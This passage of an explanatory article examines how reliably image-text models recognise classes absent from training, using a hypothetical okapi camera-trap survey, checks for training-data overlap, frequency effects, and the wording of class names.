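# Reliability of Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Recognition on Classes Unseen in Training

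## What it means to recognise a class without training on it

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. A program usually learns this from labelled examples. Engineers collect hundreds of pictures of each thing the program should name, label each picture, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. The list of names is then fixed. Zero-shot recognition adds a name to the list later without any labelled pictures of the new thing, and few-shot recognition does so with only a handful.

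A class is one of the categories an image can be assigned to, such as a species, a product or sometimes a single person. During training, the program's parameters, which are its internal numbers, are adjusted to fit the examples. A seen class has labelled examples in that training, and an unseen class has none (many papers call them "base" and "novel" classes). *Zero-shot Learning with Deep Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu, 2021) formally defines the two sets as having no class in common. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to classes rather than pictures, since every test picture is new to the program even in ordinary recognition. Zero-shot recognition assigns images to a class from its name or description, with no labelled example of it. Few-shot recognition uses a few labelled examples, or "shots", usually 1 to 16. With a single example, it is called one-shot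 recognition.

The world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2013, *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*), and labelled collections cover them very unevenly. ImageNet, a standard research collection, has 14 million pictures in about 21,000 classes. Its largest class has 3,047 pictures, while many classes have just one (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017, *Zero-Shot Learning*). Pictures of rare species are scarce, and labelling them takes an expert. New classes also appear all the time. A shop wants its checkout camera to recognise a new product the day it goes on the shelf, and a face database gains a class whenever someone adds a person to it, often with one photograph.

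Now imagine a wildlife survey in the rainforest of the north-eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves past, have produced 100,000 photographs, and the ecologists want a program to sort them into 40 species. For 39 of these, among them the leopard, the forest elephant and a striped antelope called the bongo, earlier surveys left 300 labelled photographs apiece. The fortieth is the okapi, a dark brown relative of the giraffe with white stripes on its legs and hindquarters. Of the okapi the team has five photographs. (These numbers, and all later ones about this survey, are illustrations.)

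The problem is few-shot if the team uses the five photographs, and zero-shot if it uses only the name "okapi" or a description. Either way, a photograph from the forest may show any of the 40 species, so the program must choose among seen and unseen classes at once. Researchers call this setting generalised zero-shot learning when the new classes come without examples. In the older standard setting, only unseen classes could be the answer, which is easier but much less realistic.

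### Embeddings and the angle between them

An ordinary classifier has one output for each class it was trained on, so a classifier that wasn't trained on okapis has no output for them. But before a neural network picks a class, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. After training on enough classes, the network produces similar embeddings for similar things. Xian and colleagues, for instance, took 2,048 numbers per picture from near the top of ResNet-101, a network pre-trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network produces an embedding for any picture, whether or not its class has an output, so a new class can be added by locating it among the embeddings, without a new network.

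Suppose an embedding had just two numbers. Each picture would then be an arrow on a sheet of paper, starting at the centre and ending at the point those numbers give. Two pictures of similar animals give arrows in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how nearly:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction affects the score. Suppose a new photograph is at (3, 4), the okapi at (4, 3), the leopard at (5, 0) and the elephant at (−4, 3). All four arrows have length 5. The photograph scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 against the okapi, 15 / 25 = 0.6 against the leopard and 0 against the elephant, whose arrow is at a right angle to it, so it is labelled an okapi. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single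 number represents "striped" or "tall", but the arithmetic is the same.

The methods differ in how they find the vector for an unseen class such as the okapi. Some use a list of its attributes, such as hooves and striped legs. Others feed its name, or a sentence about it, to a network that embeds text. Few-shot methods can embed the five photographs and average the results to get a prototype. All of these methods assume that seen and unseen classes share features. Le Cacheux and colleagues state this assumption for the zero-shot case, where a program can learn features such as fur, stripes and paws from the seen classes and reuse them for the unseen ones. The methods fail when the assumption is false. If no training classes differed from each other by their stripes, nothing in training pushed the network to represent stripes, and it may give an okapi the same vector as a forest buffalo.

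### Learning from one picture

The idea of using information from other classes to learn a new one is older than the networks that now do it. In *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona (2006) described an object as an arrangement of four parts, each with an appearance and a position relative to the others. Even this small model has 107 parameters, too many to determine from one picture, so they took the missing information from categories they had already learned. To learn motorbikes, they first trained ten models each of spotted cats, faces and aeroplanes. From those 30 models they computed a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that a coherent object of any sort is likely to have. The first picture of a motorbike then shifted this distribution towards motorbikes. The program averaged over all the plausible sets of values, because with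 so little data the single best-fitting set would mostly fit accidental details of the picture.

The program was tested on whether it could detect an object in 100 pictures, half of which contained it. With the prior alone, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. With one picture of a face added, it detected faces at an average rate of 82%. General knowledge about objects was not enough by itself, but it helped the program learn from a single example. When Fei-Fei and colleagues built the prior from more categories, errors fell as the number rose from one to eight, with no clear trend beyond that. However, detecting whether a face is present is far easier than picking the okapi out of 40 species.

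### Learning from a description

Without any examples of a new class, a model needs some other information about what the class looks like. *VL-Taboo* (2022) traces the problem to work by Larochelle and colleagues in 2008 on recognising classes from descriptions only; the name "zero-shot", a play on "one-shot", followed a year later. Also in 2009, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, by Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, tackled the problem with attributes, which are properties such as "striped" or "eats bamboo" that many classes share and that people can name.

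*A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), which the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) still hosts, contains 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attribute values for each class. Forty classes were used for training and ten for testing. The values describe each class rather than each image, so adding an animal requires a person to fill in only one row of 85 values.

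Direct attribute prediction, the more successful of their two methods, trains one classifier per attribute on the seen classes: one for stripes, one for hooves, and so on. Given a new picture x, each of these returns the probability that its attribute is present. The program then compares the probabilities with the row of every unseen class and picks the class c with the highest score. In the form that Xian and colleagues give, the score is a product over the attributes m = 1, …, M:

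score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the value, present or absent, of attribute m in the row for class c. The numerator is the probability of that value given the picture, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training classes.

In a hypothetical example, the classifiers return 0.8 for "horse-like" and 0.9 for "striped" on a picture of a zebra, an unseen class described as "horse-like, striped". Among the training classes, a quarter are horse-like and a fifth are striped.

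| Unseen class | Horse-like? | Striped? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebra | yes: 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2 | yes: 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Striped hyena | no: 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.27 | yes: 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Donkey | yes: 3.2 | no: 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Polar bear | no: 0.27 | no: 0.125 | 0.03 |

The classifier chooses zebra although no zebra occurred in training. Dividing by how common each attribute is raises the ratio of the zebra's score to the donkey's from 9:1 to 36:1, because stripes are unusual.

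The other method, indirect attribute prediction, first compares the picture with the seen classes. For the zebra picture, a classifier might assign probabilities of 0.6 to horse, 0.3 to tiger and 0.1 to bear. Each attribute then gets the total probability of the classes that have it, so "hooves" gets 0.6 and "striped" gets only 0.3, because tiger is the only striped animal of the three. That may be part of why this method did worse. Gao (2016), in lecture slides on the 2009 paper, gives accuracies on the ten test animals of 40.5% for the direct method and 27.8% for the indirect one, compared with 10% for guessing and 65.9% for ordinary classification. Using only descriptions of the test animals, the direct method was right about four times as often as guessing, but it was still wrong on most pictures.

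The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the attributes were independent, an assumption that *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls generally incorrect. For example, animals with hooves also tend to graze. If the program mistakes a muddy log for a hoofed leg, it will probably raise the probability of "grazes" as well, and the product will count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

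Later methods replaced the separate attribute classifiers with a single learned score, F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y), where θ(x) is the embedding of the picture, φ(y) is the list of numbers that describes class y, and W is a grid of weights learned from the seen classes. φ(y) can be a row of attributes or a word embedding, which a program computes from the way a class name occurs in ordinary text. Word embeddings made very long lists of classes possible, since nobody had written attributes for all of ImageNet, but they also reduced accuracy. By mid-2020, in the figures of Le Cacheux and colleagues, the best methods reached about 71% on ten unseen animals and 64% on 50 unseen birds, both with attributes, but 14% on 500 unseen ImageNet classes with word embeddings. The length of the list explains part of the drop. Le Cacheux and colleagues attribute the rest to the word embeddings, because the text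 around a word contains rather little information about what the thing looks like.

### Captions in place of attributes

Image-text models removed much of that difficulty, because nobody has to fill in 85 attributes. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. Both are trained together on pictures and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of an okapi", one for each class, and picks the class whose phrase is closest.

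Multimodal language models move further from the fixed list because they take a picture with a question and answer in free text, so a user can ask which species the picture shows. *FishNet++* (2025) tested both kinds of model on fish, with 35,133 written species descriptions. It computed the cosine similarity between the picture and each description for the image-text models, and asked the multimodal language models a question. The task was hard for all of them. Among the open-source models, Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, did best on frequent species, while SigLIP, an image-text model, did best on rare ones. Newer models may rank differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a multimodal language model is the better choice for an okapi.

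### Three senses of "unseen"

In 2009 the meaning of "unseen" was fairly clear, because the 40 training animals were nearly all the program had to learn from. Now that models are pre-trained, the word can mean at least three different things, and a class can be unseen in one sense but not in another.

In the weakest sense, recognising a class without training on it means that the task supplied no labelled examples of that class. For example, a survey team might ask a program to identify okapis without giving it any photographs labelled "okapi". Most papers use "zero-shot" in this sense, which doesn't specify what the model's makers trained it on beforehand.

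A stronger meaning is that the pre-training data contained no example of the class either. The animal benchmark did not meet this condition when researchers began to describe its pictures with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Xian and colleagues noticed that six of the ten "unseen" test animals, including the leopard, the chimpanzee and the giant panda, were among the 1,000 classes in that pre-training, so accuracy on the ten did not measure recognition without examples. Every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the others. Xian and colleagues drew up a new split without overlap, and on their newer set of pictures of the same 50 animals, the accuracy of direct attribute prediction was 58.7% with the old split and 46.1% with the new one. The overlap may not account for all of the 12.6-point drop, since the two splits test different animals and some animals are easier to recognise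 than others.

In the last meaning, the kind of picture is new to the model, even if the class is not. A model may have trained on thousands of okapi photographs, all taken by day in zoos with the animal centred in the frame. A camera trap at night may show only a grey hindquarter at the edge of the picture, or an animal so far off that it covers a few dozen pixels. *Cross-Modal Corroboration for Annotation-Free Wildlife Monitoring* (2026) notes that small and distant animals are hard to find in wide-angle trap pictures, and that cutting each picture into slices and searching them separately helps substantially. Conversely, a model may have seen plenty of camera-trap pictures in pre-training, but none containing an okapi.

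The same paper credits BioCLIP 2, an image-text model trained on 214 million biological images, with strong zero-shot recognition of species without extra training for each one. For the survey, this is "unseen" only in the weakest sense, because the training images very likely include some okapis, though it is unclear how many were taken by a camera in a dark forest. Good results on zoo photographs would not establish that such a model can recognise a species absent from its pre-training, or that it can find an okapi in the survey's own pictures.

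## Check whether the class was really absent from the training data

Suppose an image-text model, given only the word "okapi", finds 90 of the 100 okapis in a set of test pictures. It could have reached that 90% score by combining what it had learned about giraffes and stripes, without having seen an okapi in training. It could also have reached the same score because its pre-training data contained several thousand captioned photographs of okapis, in which case it learned the animal in the ordinary way and the survey team just didn't have to supply the examples.

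Okapi photographs in the pre-training data help a team that only wants to sort its own photographs. They become a problem when somebody uses the okapi score to predict how the model will do on another class. For example, the score is of very little use in predicting whether the model would recognise a bat that zoologists discovered last year, because no web page had a captioned photograph of the bat when the model was trained. The check also helps the team decide what to build, since a class with thousands of pictures in pre-training may need only a name, while a class with none will probably need labelled examples.

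Researchers made this mistake well before anyone trained on web captions. Xian and colleagues found that some "unseen" test animals were among the ImageNet classes used to train the feature network. Correcting the split was easy because ImageNet has a list of classes that anyone can compare with the test classes. But the corrected split only rules out overlap with ImageNet. If CLIP replaces the old feature network, the test classes may no longer be unseen, since CLIP learned from web pictures that may well include all 50 animals in the dataset. This overlap is harder to check because the pictures come with captions that nobody has sorted into classes.

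### Counting a class in web data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five public datasets of captioned images. The concepts were the class names from 17 recognition tests, plus nouns from ten tests of image search and image generation. The datasets ranged from 3 million image-caption pairs to about 400 million in LAION-400M. The researchers then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models trained on those datasets, including ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

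They reduced every word in the captions to its dictionary form and built an index from words to captions. For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", they looked up each word separately and kept the captions that contained all of them. They tagged the images with RAM++, a network that detects which items from a given list appear in an image. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7. The final count for a concept was the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image matched.

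One search is not enough to check whether the survey's bongo was in the training data. Searching captions for "bongo" returns drums as well as antelopes, and it misses a photograph of a bongo captioned "Day 3 at the lodge". Such mismatches between captions and pictures are common. Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept in 5% to 36% of caption-picture pairs, depending on the dataset. They checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand and got similar figures.

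Requiring both matches excludes the drums but makes the count too low, since it still misses the lodge photograph. The image search is also somewhat circular, because RAM++ has to recognise a rare class to count it, and recognition tends to fail on rare classes. Udandarao and colleagues accepted some missed pictures in exchange for fewer false matches, so a count of zero in their data doesn't prove that the class was absent.

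### Ten times the pictures for a few more points

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of matching pairs for a class, then roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here a is the accuracy at a count of one, and b is the number of points gained each time n grows tenfold. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 raises accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, though the first step adds 900 pictures and the second adds 9,000. The phrase "exponential data" in the title means that steady gains need exponentially more examples. The same pattern appeared in image search and image generation, and with three different prompt wordings.

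Udandarao and colleagues also report the CLIP models' average accuracy for classes in each range of counts. ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 are image networks, and ViT-L-14 is the larger of the two.

| Pre-training data and network | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-3M, ViT-B-16 | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
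| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

With CC-12M, accuracy rises from 25.6% to 57.1% over three tenfold steps, or about 10.5 points a step. With LAION-400M and the larger network, the gain is about 6 points a step. The gains are only roughly equal across steps, and for both LAION models the last is the largest. Some of the curves dip a little at very high counts. Udandarao and colleagues suspect this comes from words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", and from broad classes such as "dog", whose pictures vary widely.

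Models trained on the three smaller datasets did clearly worse on classes with a count of zero than on classes with even a few pictures. The paper describes this as the general result, but the LAION-400M models in the table did about as well on zero-count classes as on classes with one to ten pictures. The larger LAION-400M network reached 60.4% accuracy on zero-count classes.

That could be real recognition without examples, since a model that has learned many birds may be able to identify another from its name. But a strict search through 400 million pairs can easily miss a few dozen pictures of a class, which would be enough for a model to learn something from. Some of the tests also have short answer lists, and with ten options, a model can get an unfamiliar class right by ruling out the nine it knows. The figures are consistent with all three explanations.

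Among classes with one to ten matching pictures, the same kind of network scored 12.0% after training on 3 million pairs and 52.1% after training on 400 million. The comparison is rough because the classes in the two groups differ and the undercount is probably larger in the larger dataset. Still, a gap of 40 points suggests that pictures of other classes help a good deal.

### Is it really the frequency?

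Models might recognize frequent classes better only because a larger set of training pictures is more likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million image-text pairs, removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures, and evaluated a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy dropped considerably, but a class's frequency in the training data still predicted how well the model recognized it. They found the same trend in models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures with synthetic captions, where the mix of classes was deliberately different from that of the web.

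Neither control varied only the number of pictures of a class, so models may do badly on rare classes partly because those classes are harder to recognize. For example, a Kentucky warbler looks much more like other warblers than a pizza looks like other food.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*. They grouped the training images into about 50,000 clusters of similar images and varied how often the model trained on each cluster. A cluster of cᵢ images got a share of the training proportional to cᵢ^α, so α = 1 matches the cluster sizes and α = 0 gives every cluster the same share. The best value they found was α = 0.2, which gives a cluster of a million images only about four times as much training as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as much.

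They tested the result on "Let It Wag!", a set of rare classes compiled by Udandarao and colleagues. With the same number of training samples from LAION-400M, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 31.9% with random sampling to 42.1% with their method, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 65.0%. This is fairly good evidence that frequency itself accounts for some of the difference in accuracy, since the classes were the same in both runs. On another dataset, however, the method raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered it on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. Resampling also only repeats rare pictures that are already in the data, so it can't help a class that has none.

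### How far accuracy falls on rare classes

In every dataset that Udandarao and colleagues examined, more than two-thirds of the concepts appeared an almost negligible number of times for the dataset's size. To build the "Let It Wag!" test set, they picked 290 of the least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 pictures from the web. All 40 CLIP models they tested did markedly worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes to tell apart and "Let It Wag!" has only 290.

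The median class in the set had a count of about 98, so this tests rare classes rather than absent ones. For a class that is truly missing, the drop is probably more than 20 points. Later measurements also show larger drops. Liang and colleagues report that OpenAI's original CLIP scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on the rare classes, a gap of 30 points. The smallest gap among the fully trained models they compared was 21 points. Their own best model scored 72.6% and 52.0%.

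The 2024 paper contains some evidence on the other side. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with 1.58 extra points on "Let It Wag!", so the gap narrows as models improve. If one model beats another by 10 points on ImageNet, the line predicts a lead of almost 16 on the rare classes. How long that continues is unclear. When Liang and colleagues moved to a network with nearly three times as many parameters, ImageNet accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.3% but accuracy on the rare classes only from 42.1% to 44.5%, so the gap widened. (They shortened the captions for the larger network, which may have played a part.)

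### A familiar class in an unfamiliar kind of picture

A class can be present in the pre-training data while the kind of picture being tested is missing. For example, the data may show okapis only in zoos. CLIP recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet photographs did. But CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches and paintings, so this result may not be the evidence of generalisation to new kinds of picture that many researchers took it to be.

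Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, filtered renditions (drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures) out of the training data and retrained CLIP. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous cases, and used these labels to train a classifier to sort 200 million pictures. They set the classifier strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures it accepted as photographs were photographs, which left 57 million. They then compared a CLIP model trained on these with one trained on a random 57 million from the same source, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions.

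The model trained without renditions scored slightly higher on photographs (39.7% against 37.0%) but much lower on renditions (17.8% against 39.6%). When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million of its 57 million photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%. They repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million pictures, and the relative loss stayed about the same.

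An earlier study had removed only near-copies of the test pictures from the training data, and CLIP still did well on drawings afterwards, which looked like good evidence of generalisation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifier on the data from that study and found that at least 6.4% of it, around 11 million pictures, was still renditions. So the check has to cover the kind of picture as well as near-copies of the test pictures.

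An accuracy of 17.8% is poor but above zero, and training on more varied pictures can raise it. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They tested every model on sketches of the same group of classes. In the table, "rival classes" are the other classes the model could choose in the test.

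| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of rival classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, and sketches of rival classes | 28.1% |
| The same, and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| The same, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

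Training on four other styles raised the model's accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even though training included no sketches from that collection. Yet adding sketches of rival classes, meaning the other possible answers, lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut: a sketch always shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. Their results support this, since accuracy was almost 9 points higher when the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers than when they showed rivals.

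The okapi survey could have the same problem. If the model's earlier training pictures showed okapis only in zoos, and the team trains it further on camera-trap pictures of the other 39 species, it may learn to assign every camera-trap picture to one of those 39. The experiments used drawings and small models, so this is a guess, but the team can test it by comparing how often the model finds okapis before and after the extra training.

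Variety did not help at all with doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes got 50.7% on new doodles of those classes but 1.7% on doodles of the others, which it had learned well from photographs. Kempf and colleagues first blamed captions that named the style, but with neutral captions the figure for the other classes was still only 0.7%. They then found that doodles shared fewer of the network's important neurons with other styles. Learning a class from photographs apparently did little to help the model recognize doodles of it. It's hard to tell in advance whether night-time trap pictures will behave more like sketches or doodles, so finding out requires a test on real trap pictures.

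### When the training data are open

If the model's makers have published the training data, the team can search them. For the okapi it would go roughly like this:

1. List the names people might use: "okapi", the scientific name *Okapia johnstoni*, "forest giraffe", and the name in other languages if the dataset has captions in them.
2. Search the captions for all of these and remove other meanings, such as a company called Okapi.
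3. Search the images separately, either with a tagging network or by embedding the five okapi photographs and retrieving the closest pictures in the dataset. This finds okapis that the captions don't mention.
4. Look through a few hundred of the results by hand. Note how many really show an okapi, and how many of those come from a camera trap or were taken at night.
5. Search for near-copies of the test pictures. Using recent photographs helps, but Udandarao and colleagues, who accepted only pictures from after January 2023 for "Let It Wag!", point out that this doesn't rule out overlap.

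I would search the images even if the caption search finds nothing, because missing captions are a common cause of false zeros. The team should also search any data used to train the model further after pre-training. A model already adapted to African wildlife may have been trained on images of okapis at that stage.

A search that finds 3,000 okapis shows that the class was in the training data, but one that finds none doesn't fully establish that it was absent, for the reasons given above. Researchers could settle the question by deleting everything that looks like an okapi and training again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions. Each of their runs took several days on four or eight A100 processors, for a model that is small by current standards, so hardly anyone will do that for one species. An easier option is to count how often each of the 40 species appears in the training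 data and report accuracy separately for the rare and the common ones. If accuracy falls steeply as the counts fall, a good average is weak evidence that the model can recognize a species with a count near zero.

### When the training data are closed

OpenAI never released the training data for the original CLIP, and the makers of most leading multimodal language models don't release theirs either. The only evidence about whether a class was in these models' training data is therefore indirect and fairly weak.

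The best substitute is probably a count in an open dataset. Udandarao and colleagues found that counts for the same concepts were correlated across four open datasets whose makers had collected and filtered them differently, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.97. Models with closed training data also lost accuracy on "Let It Wag!", whose classes were chosen using counts in open data. But LAION-400M, the largest of the four, had the lowest correlations with the others, between 0.63 and 0.76. At 0.63, one dataset's counts explain only about 40% of the variation in the other's. An open-data count can be badly wrong for a single species, for instance if the company that trained the model bought a wildlife archive. Newer models may also have trained on far more pictures, so a class missing from LAION-400M could still have thousands of examples in their data.

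The frequency of a class's name in ordinary text is an even less direct indication of whether the class was in the training data. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) compared the frequency of 11 emotion words in Google Books with how well two multimodal language models recognised each emotion in video clips. It scored recognition with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the clips showing an emotion and seldom applies the label wrongly. The correlation between English word frequency and F1 was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini scored 0.60 on happiness and 0.09 on helplessness, while Qwen scored 0.54 and 0.

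Eleven words is a small sample, and common emotions may simply be easier to see. Most people would find a smile easier to spot than helplessness. Two specialised video networks with no language component, trained on clips in which the rare emotions were scarce, also did much worse on those emotions. Agarwal and colleagues take this as further evidence that frequency matters, but the result would be the same if the rare emotions were just harder to recognise. Their better argument is that the errors went in one direction. The models often called disappointment "sadness" but almost never called sadness "disappointment", whereas two emotions that merely look alike should be confused both ways. Training Qwen on an equal number of clips per emotion also improved its results on the rare ones. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues describe word frequency as a correlational proxy and don't claim that it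 is the cause.

A team can also compare rare and frequent classes within its own test. In *FishNet++*, GPT-4o correctly identified 17.9% of pictures of frequent species and 1.2% of pictures of rare ones. A species counted as rare if the collection had only one or two pictures of it. Rarity in the collection is only a guess at rarity in the pre-training data, but it is a reasonable one, because species from deep water or little-studied regions are likely to be scarce on the web as well. The pictures of rare species don't seem to have been worse, since Qwen2.5-VL located the fish in 95.2% of them, compared with 91.5% of the pictures of frequent species.

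The gap between frequent and rare species shrinks when the model only has to identify the genus or family. GPT-4o scored 34.2% on frequent species and 14.1% on rare ones for genus, and 53.6% and 37.4% for family. So it could often roughly identify the type of fish even when it had hardly any chance of naming the species. These are older models and the scores have probably risen since, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a new one.

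*FishNet++* also includes a text-only test in which a model translates between the common and scientific names of a species. Qwen2.5-VL got 3.6% of the fish right and 40.0% of the species in a well-known set of birds. The comparison somewhat favors the birds, since there were only 200 of them, mainly from North America, against 35,133 fish. If a model can't match *Okapia johnstoni* to the okapi, its training data probably didn't include many captions that use the scientific name. A correct match is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the name from an encyclopedia article and still have been trained on few pictures of the animal.

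When the training data is closed, the only strong evidence that a class was absent is usually that the class is newer than the model. The shop from the first section can be confident that a model released in March was not trained on photographs of a biscuit packet designed in June. It should still check whether the packet resembles older ones. If the June design is last year's packet with a new flavour on the front, the training data may include hundreds of nearly identical pictures, and the model's score will be a poor guide to how well it would recognise a product with an entirely new design.

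## Classify images from class names alone

The easiest classifier for the survey team to build needs only an image-text model such as CLIP and the names of the 40 species, and none of the team's okapi photographs. Setting it up takes an afternoon. How well it works depends on a few choices that look trivial, above all which name the team uses for each animal.

### Training on matching pairs

Image-text models learn by contrastive training, which rewards them for telling matching pictures and captions from mismatched ones. At each step, the program takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions. The image network turns picture i into an embedding vᵢ, and the text network turns caption j into an embedding tⱼ. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Of these N × N similarities, only N belong to true pairs. For picture i, the loss, which is the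 number that training tries to reduce, is

lossᵢ = −log( exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among the N candidates, and s is a scale factor explained below. The loss is 0.13 when that probability is 0.88 and 2.1 when it is 0.12. A corresponding formula scores each caption against all the pictures, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of the two losses. SigLIP instead classifies each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not, which made training more stable according to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025).

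Anything in the picture that helps to find the right caption, including the sea behind an albatross, reduces this loss, so the embedding need not represent the animal in particular. Most of the wrong captions in a batch describe something completely different, such as a kitchen or a wedding, so training rarely requires the model to distinguish a bongo from another striped antelope.

### From similarities to percentages

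Classification repeats the training task with one phrase per species in place of the captions. The text network encodes each phrase only once, which gives an embedding t_c for class c. For a new photograph with embedding v, the probability of class c is

p(c | v) = exp(s · cos(v, t_c)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(v, tₖ))

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The scale s is the inverse of what many papers call the temperature. CLIP learned its value during training, with a ceiling of 100, as Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*.

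Suppose the list has only three names, and a photograph has similarities of 0.28 with "okapi", 0.26 with "zebra" and 0.20 with "horse". At a scale of 100 these become 28, 26 and 20. Only the differences matter, so we can subtract 28 from each and take exponentials:

| Class | Similarity | Exponential | Probability at s = 100 | Probability at s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Okapi | 0.28 | exp(0) = 1 | 88% | 34.4% |
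| Zebra | 0.26 | exp(−2) = 0.135 | 12% | 33.8% |
| Horse | 0.20 | exp(−8) = 0.0003 | 0.03% | 31.8% |

A lead of 0.02 makes the okapi more than seven times as probable as the zebra, and a lead of 0.05 would make it about 150 times as probable. Without the scale factor, the okapi could be more than seven times as probable only if its embedding pointed in exactly the same direction as the photograph's and the zebra's pointed in the opposite direction.

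The scale never changes which class comes first, so it affects the percentages but not the accuracy. (A later section covers whether answers given at 88% are right 88% of the time.) The percentages also depend on which classes are on the list. If the team forgot to include the okapi, the model would label the same photograph a zebra at 99.8%, although its similarity to "zebra" would still be 0.26.

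On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Volkov and colleagues measured 77.0% accuracy for the original CLIP (2021) and 85.0% for SigLIP 2 (2025). They estimate that about 20% of ImageNet labels have some kind of problem, so label problems probably account for part of SigLIP 2's 15% error rate.

### Which name to type

*Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) reports that CLIP ranked the right class first for 64.2% of ImageNet pictures and among its top five for 89.4%. Many of the near misses came from the wording of the class names. CLIP labelled most pictures of the class "balloon" as airships, and changing the name to "hot-air balloon" often fixed such errors. It could also label elephants in the class "tusker" as "Asian elephant", which contains the word "elephant".

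Newer models are less sensitive to the wording of class names, but it still affects their accuracy. ImageNet took its original names from WordNet, a dictionary database, and OpenAI later rewrote them to be clearer. Volkov and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 with the bare name as the prompt, and it scored 81.1% with the WordNet names and 83.5% with the rewritten ones.

For animals and plants, the choice between Latin and English names can matter far more. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. It also tested using whichever name appeared more often in the training captions.

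| Test | Scientific name | Common name | More frequent name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 birds (Aves) | 11.1% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| 200 birds (CUB) | 6.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| 810 species of many kinds (iNat) | 9.2% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| 102 flowers | 77.3% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

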